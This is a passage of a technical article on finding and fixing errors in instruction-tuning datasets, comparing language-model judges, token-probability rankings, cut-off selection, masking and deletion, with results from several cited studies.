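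Model judges make mistakes even when they are given a reference answer. In *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025), judges compared answers to school maths problems with the correct ones. Gemma-2-27b had a false positive rate of 15%, and GPT-4o had a false negative rate of 10%. All of these mistakes involved units. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) also gave judges a reference answer and found them generally weaker than other techniques at detecting planted factual errors.

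Grades are often too coarse for ranking. *DKL* (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those with a 10. This removed about 71% of the ill-formed pairs that people had identified, but it removed 827 of the 2,694 pairs overall. If hundreds of pairs share a grade, the grades would give little help to a reviewer who has time to check only 200.

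### Shared blind spots

The most serious problem for instruction data is that a judge may be lenient towards text that resembles its own. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared GPT-4's preferences with people's on pairs of chatbot answers, one of which GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

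Language models that judge answers may prefer their own because those answers have low perplexity. Most of the open models that Wataoka and colleagues tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whether or not they had written the answers themselves. Judges and probability scores could therefore both miss a fluent invention, such as the Alpaca tweet about 63 rescued bears.

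Self-preference bias also affects questions with objective answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass given tests, and compared the verdicts with the real outcomes. Eight models were significantly more likely to approve faulty code if they had written it themselves. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, but it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it probably approved very little faulty code from other models.

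Repeated errors could explain this bias without any favouritism, because a model that misinterprets a problem when it writes code will probably misinterpret it again when it judges the code. For Alpaca, whose responses came from an OpenAI model, a judge from another company is therefore the safer choice. In a separate test on instruction-following, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

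### Cost and access

The table converts published costs into a cost per example and a total for 52,000 pairs, the size of the Alpaca dataset. The first three rows use costs from Nahum and colleagues, and the last two use costs from Jin and colleagues.

| Method | Per example | 52,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prompt, one-token answer | $0.007 | $370 |
| GPT-4 and PaLM2, four prompts each | $0.029 | $1,500 |
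| Three crowdworkers | $1.43 | $74,000 |
| o3 agent, BIRD | $0.44 | $23,000 |
| o3 agent, Spider | $1.11 | $58,000 |

Token probabilities cost almost nothing if someone is already tuning a model on the data. A judge that gives one-word answers is affordable for most datasets, but one that reasons at length or uses tools can cost more than the training run. The prices are for older models and will have changed, so the ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts.

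*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) built a judge that takes less compute by training simple classifiers on the internal states of a small model. Llama-2-7B-Chat performed about as well when trained on data filtered by these classifiers as when trained on data filtered by DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. Both filters generally beat random selection.

Scoring a response by probability requires a model that returns probabilities for text it didn't generate, and this requirement can matter more than price. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't get these probabilities for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they left both out of their perplexity analysis. A judge only has to produce an answer. If the probabilities of its verdicts aren't available, one can ask it several times and count the verdicts.

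### Using one method to choose what the other reads

Nahum and colleagues used models to choose what experts should read, as did Jin and colleagues. Another option is to merge two rankings. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) scores instruction data by how familiar a model is with its content. Selecting by familiarity alone reduced made-up statements but made the trained model worse at following instructions, so the final method combines the familiarity ranking with one from a model trained on expert preferences.

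Nobody seems to have tested the cheapest arrangement on instruction data, which is to use average probability to choose examples for a judge model, then use the judge to choose which of those a person checks. A rough estimate of its value could assume that 2,500 of 50,000 pairs are wrong, that the most suspicious tenth by average probability contains a quarter of those errors, and that the judge performs as the SQL agent did on BIRD, flagging 87% of errors and 20% of sound examples at $0.44 per example.

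| | Judge reads everything | Judge reads the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the judge | $22,000 | $2,200 |
| Pairs flagged for a person | 11,675 | 1,419 |
| Errors among them | 2,175 (19%) | 544 (38%) |

Preselection cuts the judge's cost per error found from about $10 to $4 and doubles the share of flagged pairs that are real errors, but it misses more than three quarters of the errors. It therefore suits someone with a small budget much better than someone who needs a clean dataset.

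The calculation also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all examples. If judges tend to flag text because it is improbable, they will raise more false alarms in the top tenth, where nearly all the text is improbable. Running the judge on a few hundred random pairs from the other nine tenths would give an estimate of how many errors the preselection misses, excluding those the judge also misses.

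## From a ranking to a cleaned dataset

Whether a person or a judge model reads the suspicious pairs, someone still has to decide how far down the ranking to go and what to do with each error. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Tune a model on the dataset and record the token probabilities after each epoch, or load a finished model and run it over the data once.
2. Turn each response's probabilities, including that of the end-of-response marker, into one score.
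3. Sort the pairs with the most suspicious first.
4. Choose a cut-off, or just the number of pairs there is time to read.
5. Inspect the pairs on the suspicious side of the cut-off, and look for a shared cause when several have the same flaw.
6. Correct the errors, drop them or exclude them from the loss, then train the final model.

If the data is divided into tasks, it makes sense to rank the tasks first. Anyone with enough compute for more training runs can also retrain and re-rank after each batch of corrections, as Weber and Plank did.

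### Choosing a cut-off

When a person reads everything, the available time sets the cut-off. An automatic filter has to get one from somewhere else. Pleiss and colleagues found a way to set it for the area under the margin without any checked labels, by adding errors on purpose and measuring their margins:

1. In a dataset of $N$ images and $c$ classes, pick $N/(c+1)$ images at random and give them a made-up class, number $c+1$. With 45,000 images and 100 classes, that is about 446 images. They call these threshold samples.
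2. Train the network up to the first drop in the learning rate, recording every image's margin.
3. Find the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' margins. Any other image with a margin at or below that value counts as mislabelled. (In their version of the score, a low margin is suspicious.)
4. Repeat with different threshold samples, because the first run can't judge the images it relabelled.

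The two half-length runs take about as much computation as one normal run. The made-up class guarantees that every threshold sample is mislabeled, whereas a random label from the existing classes could accidentally correct a mistake. The number of samples makes the new class about as common as the others.

A fixed cut-off such as zero wouldn't work. When Pleiss and colleagues made 40% of the labels wrong in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had negative margins. They also removed different amounts of the original CIFAR-100, starting with the most suspect images, and retrained each time. Test error was lowest near the cut-off that the threshold samples gave.

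Free text has no direct counterpart to the made-up class, because there is no fixed list of answers to extend. One could add a new token to the vocabulary and use it as the whole response for 1% of the pairs, but the resulting cut-off would catch almost nothing. A model that hasn't memorised those pairs would give the token a probability of about 0.01, whereas a wrong response is mostly ordinary words. Even a bad one may have an average probability of 0.4, and the Alpaca item with the wrong mean could easily reach 0.8.

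Swapping responses between instructions makes planted errors more realistic, but they are still easier to find than natural ones, so a cut-off based on them would catch gross mismatches but miss wrong numbers. Planted errors are more useful for estimating recall than for choosing a cut-off. For example, someone worried about arithmetic mistakes could change the numbers in 200 correct responses before scoring, count how many rank near the top, and then restore the originals.

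Another option is to infer the cut-off from the distribution of the scores. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) fitted two overlapping curves to a model's confidence values, treated one as clean and the other as noisy, and put the cut-off where both were equally likely. This method requires only scores between 0 and 1, so it would also work with average probability. But if only 2% of the pairs are errors, the second curve may well describe difficult examples rather than errors.

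### Precision when errors are rare

Like average precision, the precision of a cut-off looks better on a benchmark full of errors than on a real dataset. Let $\pi$ be the share of errors in the data, $r$ the share of errors that a detector flags and $f$ the share of sound examples that it flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The table applies this to a detector that catches half of the errors in a set of 50,000 pairs and flags 10% of the correct pairs. The last column compares the detector's precision with that of reading pairs at random.

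| Share of errors | Pairs flagged | Errors among them | Precision | Gain over random reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15,000 | 12,500 | 83% | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 9,000 | 5,000 | 56% | 2.8 times |
| 8% | 6,600 | 2,000 | 30% | 3.8 times |
| 2% | 5,400 | 500 | 9% | 4.6 times |

The detector is equally good in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer errors to find, while the number of false alarms stays at a few thousand. The error rate in Donkii's marked examples is close to the first row, but most real datasets are probably closer to the last. At an error rate of 2%, half of the flagged pairs would be errors only if the detector flagged about 1% of the sound pairs and still caught half of the errors.

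The last column shows the opposite trend, so a benchmark like Donkii overstates precision but understates how much time a ranking saves. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer has to read 50 random pairs to find one error, but only 11 flagged ones. A precision of 9% is therefore useful when a person checks every flagged pair, but a program that deletes them all loses almost ten sound pairs for each error it removes.

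It therefore helps to estimate the error rate before choosing between the two. If a reviewer reads 300 random pairs and finds 6 errors, the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%. The reviewer can then work down the ranking in batches and stop when several batches in a row have error rates no higher than this estimate.

### Correcting, dropping and masking

The three ways of dealing with an error differ in how much of the example they keep. Training normally adds up the loss over all $L$ tokens of a response. With a weight $w_l$ for each token, the loss becomes

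$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l \log p_l.$$

Dropping a pair amounts to setting all its weights to 0, while masking sets only some of them to 0. Correcting changes the tokens and leaves every weight at 1.

Correcting the Alpaca item means replacing both instances of 6.4 with 6.8. Dropping the item requires no judgment but loses a sound explanation of how to calculate a mean. Masking the two wrong numbers keeps the explanation and stops the model from learning to write 6.4. However, masked tokens remain in the context, so the model still learns to continue a text that contains the wrong number.

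Masking also requires knowing which tokens are wrong, and a score for the whole response doesn't identify them. The individual token probabilities might reveal the first 6.4, but probably not its repetition. If a prompt asks for a summary but the article is missing, no summary can be correct, so the reviewer has to supply the article, drop the pair or replace the response with a request for the text.

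### Scattered and systematic errors

How much of this work is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors do. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter T5 model twice. The first training set had 6,985 examples from 117 Super-Natural Instructions tasks, including the 17 flawed tasks, and about 8% of the examples were wrong. The second set replaced the wrong examples with corrected examples from the same tasks.

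On tasks that neither model had trained on, the model trained on errors scored 35.7 and the model trained on corrected data scored 35.9 on RougeL, a measure of how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. Such a small difference could easily be chance, so the correction had no clear benefit.

T0, by contrast, always responded with an empty string to prompts that used its faulty template, because its training data contained no other response to them. This error was systematic, affecting a whole group of examples, whereas a scattered error is a single wrong answer among many correct ones to similar prompts.

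The two tests also measured different things. The errors in the retraining test were fairly concentrated, since they all came from 17 tasks, but the model was tested on other tasks. The result therefore shows that errors in one group of tasks did little harm elsewhere. The model trained on those errors might have done much worse on new questions from the same 17 tasks, just as T0 failed only on its faulty template.

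Higher error rates do cause clear harm. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tuned three models on data with 20%, 30% or 40% errors and tested them on clean data. The errors were flipped labels for reviews, answers taken from other questions for reading questions, and unrelated sentences in place of French translations. Separate runs left the responses unchanged and put typing errors in about 10% of the input words. The table shows accuracy for reviews, F1 for questions and BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, for translation.

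| Task and model | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong | 40% with input typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Reviews, Llama 2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Questions, Llama 2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
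| Translation, Llama 2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Wrong responses did by far the most harm, while grammatical errors in the input and typing errors hardly mattered. The stray text that average probability missed in Alpaca's input fields therefore probably does little harm, if it acts like a typing error. Some of the results look like chance, though, such as Llama 2 doing worse on questions with 30% errors than with 40%.

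Translation performance dropped surprisingly little, perhaps because training on unrelated sentences doesn't make any particular wrong translation much more probable, whereas flipping a review's label always makes the same wrong answer more probable. This explanation fits question answering less well, because its wrong answers were random too, and Qwen2 still lost 18 points.

A language model's mistakes are often systematic. Merdjanovska and colleagues trained small models to find names in text, using labels written by much larger models. On four datasets, the small models scored 9 to 17 points lower than when they trained on clean labels. They scored within about three points of the large models that wrote the labels, so they seem to have learned many of the large models' mistakes. A model trained on Alpaca could learn mistakes in the same way, since Alpaca's responses also came from a language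 model.

Systematic errors are harder to remove as well. Pleiss and colleagues gave 40% of the images in CIFAR-10 a wrong label, either at random or always that of the next class in a list. Before cleaning, both kinds did about the same harm:

| Wrong labels in CIFAR-10 | Error without cleaning | Error after cleaning | Error with only correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3% | 12.5% | 9.7% |
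| Always the next class | 43.7% | 41.3% | 10.8% |

If 40% of bird photographs have the label "dog", the network learns to give "dog" a probability of about 40% for such a photograph. A mislabelled photograph then has a margin only slightly lower than a correctly labelled one. The threshold samples follow no such pattern, so their margins are much lower and the cut-off misses most of the errors.

### Training after deletion

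The table shows results for the original datasets, without added errors. Removing the flagged images helped most in the datasets with the worst labels.

| Image dataset | Removed | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing100K (labels from web searches) | 16.7% | 35.8% | 33.5% |
| WebVision50 (labels from web searches) | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
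| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet (carefully checked) | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

Evidence for text is less consistent. In *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that masks single tokens and compared it with dropping the 5% of examples with the highest perplexity. This comparison directly tests automatic cleaning by one of the four Donkii scores. They tested ten combinations of model and training method, using models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows mean accuracy across the ten, and how many did better after the deletion than with ordinary training.

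| Test | Ordinary training | Highest-perplexity 5% dropped | Improved by dropping | Tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 37.1 | 41.4 | 9 of 10 | 45.7 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 30.4 | 31.4 | 5 of 10 | 37.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 5 of 10 | 38.3 |
| FiQA (finance) | 14.5 | 13.5 | 3 of 10 | 19.3 |

Deletion helped in 22 of the 40 cases, close to what chance would produce, and most of the clear gains were on GSM8K. Individual results varied widely. On MATH-500, one 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 65.3% to 55.7% after about 150 of its 3,000 training examples were deleted. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 25.8% to 36.9% after about 50 of 1,000 were deleted. Deleting so few examples shouldn't usually change scores this much, so part of the variation is probably chance.

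It is also unknown how many of the dropped examples were wrong. In a fairly clean set of worked solutions, most of the examples with the highest perplexity may be unusual but correct. The experiment therefore shows the effect of deleting high-perplexity examples without checking them, but not whether removing real errors helps.

### Masking tokens within a response

The masking method did better than deletion on all four tests, but it isn't a form of error detection. It masks a token if any of three conditions holds:

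- The untuned model pays it very little attention.
- The untuned model already gives it a probability above 95%.
- The token's vector is far from the average for the dataset, which suggests that the token has little to do with the topic.

The second condition is the reverse of an error ranking, because it removes the most probable tokens and keeps the improbable ones. In one GSM8K solution it masks the 216 in "220 − 4 = 216", which the model could already work out. A wrong result would likely have a low probability, so this condition would keep it.

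It is odd that masking such tokens helps. The gradient of a token's loss with respect to its own logit is proportional to $1 - p_l$, so it is only a twentieth as large for a token with a probability of 0.95 as for one with a probability near 0. Yang and colleagues prove a similar bound. Masking may help because training programs usually average the loss over the tokens they count, so masking the easy ones gives each remaining token more weight. If so, the method would also give more weight to wrong tokens, and errors in the data would do more harm.

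Across six combinations of model and task, this condition alone raised mean accuracy from 30.7% to 34.5%, and all three conditions together raised it to 40.1%. The exact cut-offs mattered a lot. When Yang and colleagues varied the number of masked tokens by 3% in 27 combinations, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, accuracy ranged from 44.3% to 56.2%, and the highest value came from their own setting. The mean was 49.8%, compared with 42.9% for ordinary training. The gain on a new dataset is therefore probably closer to 7 points than to 13.

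Merdjanovska and colleagues do use masking against label errors. Their task gives every token a label, which is either a type of name or "no name". During training, they mask tokens where the model's prediction differs from the label and its confidence is below the cut-off. The important choice is which disagreements to consider. The table shows F1 for DistilBERT, a small model, averaged over three sets of labels per dataset, all generated by language models.

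| Dataset | No masking | One cut-off for all disagreements | Possible missing names only | Possible wrong names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (biomedical) | 69.6 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| OntoNotes (mixed text) | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 62.2 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 63.2 |

A single cut-off for all disagreements did worse than no masking on three of the four datasets. Merdjanovska and colleagues suggest that confidence is distributed differently for names and ordinary words, and ordinary words are far more common. A cut-off that suits one group would then remove many correct labels from the other. Masking both groups with separate cut-offs did worse than no masking on every dataset, apparently because it removed too much of the training data.

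The best mask for each dataset gained 0.8 to 2.0 points, counting two narrower masks not in the table, but choosing it requires knowing which errors are most common. The researchers recommend the mask for missing names as a default, though it gained only 0.65 points on average. When they used the true labels to mask exactly the wrong tokens, the results on NoiseBench were almost as good as with clean data. Masking therefore works well, and most of the potential gain is lost because the wrong tokens are not detected accurately enough.

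For instruction data, this is a reason to use a separate cut-off for each type of task. But separate cut-offs could hide an error that affects a whole task, as could subtracting each task's average score.

### Repair by language models

A language model can also both find and repair errors itself. In *AutoDataBench*, the test with planted errors in function-calling data, seven leading models each made three attempts at cleaning about 40,000 examples. They could submit up to 16,000 examples at a time, and the benchmark trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, on each submission. They had to write programs to clean the data instead of editing examples one at a time, and they could use a 4-billion-parameter model for bulk work.

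| Training data | Accuracy on similar requests | Accuracy on a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the corrupted data | 70.5 | 55.2 |
| Data cleaned by the models | 80.8 to 82.0 | 57.3 to 59.4 |
| Sample of the original clean data | 81.7 | 60.2 |

Cleaning recovered nearly all of the loss on similar requests and an average of about two thirds on the hidden test, a public benchmark of function calls. The difference probably has to do with feedback. After each round of training, the models received their accuracy on similar requests and could try again, and the best attempt by that measure was kept. The best attempts averaged 8.1 points higher than the first, so first attempts must have averaged about 73%, less than 3 points above the random sample.

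So most of the gain came after the first round of cleaning, once the models had feedback on how their changes affected training. In one strong run, the model GLM-5.2 found that wrong function arguments were limiting accuracy. It converted numbers stored as text into numeric values but left non-numeric identifiers unchanged, even where the function's description was inconsistent about types. A ranking by probability can't make such a repair, but it could help a model decide which examples to check first.

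The models could also remove duplicates and change the mix of examples, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of repairing errors. That may be why some of them slightly beat the clean sample on similar requests.

### The cost in rare and difficult examples

The sound examples that cleaning by score removes are those to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so they include difficult tasks, unusual styles and subjects with few examples. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that difficult items can be the most useful ones for training. Pleiss and colleagues reported that a rival method, which filtered images by cross-validation, removed 27% of CIFAR-100 and raised the test error from 33.0% to 38.2%. They suspect that it removed difficult images as if they were mislabelled.

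Some sound examples can be removed without much loss, though. When 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100 were wrong, training on the images that Pleiss and colleagues' method kept gave an error of 34.5%, compared with 35.5% for training on exactly the correctly labelled images. They think their method also removed ambiguous images that did more harm than good.

Rare groups are most at risk from deletion. Suppose 500 of 50,000 pairs are in a language that the scoring model knows poorly, and 300 of them fall among the 5,400 most suspicious pairs. Deleting all 5,400 would remove 11% of the dataset but 60% of that language. The average test score would hardly change, since few test questions are likely to be in that language. Pleiss and colleagues warn that any automatic method for finding errors can create or amplify biases in this way.

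Reading the pairs before deleting them avoids most of this damage, provided the reviewer can judge them. If that would take too long, capping the share removed from any one task or language at least keeps the losses even. It is also worth training a second model on the original data with the same number of examples removed at random. If that model does as well as the one trained on the cleaned data, the ranking was no better than random removal.
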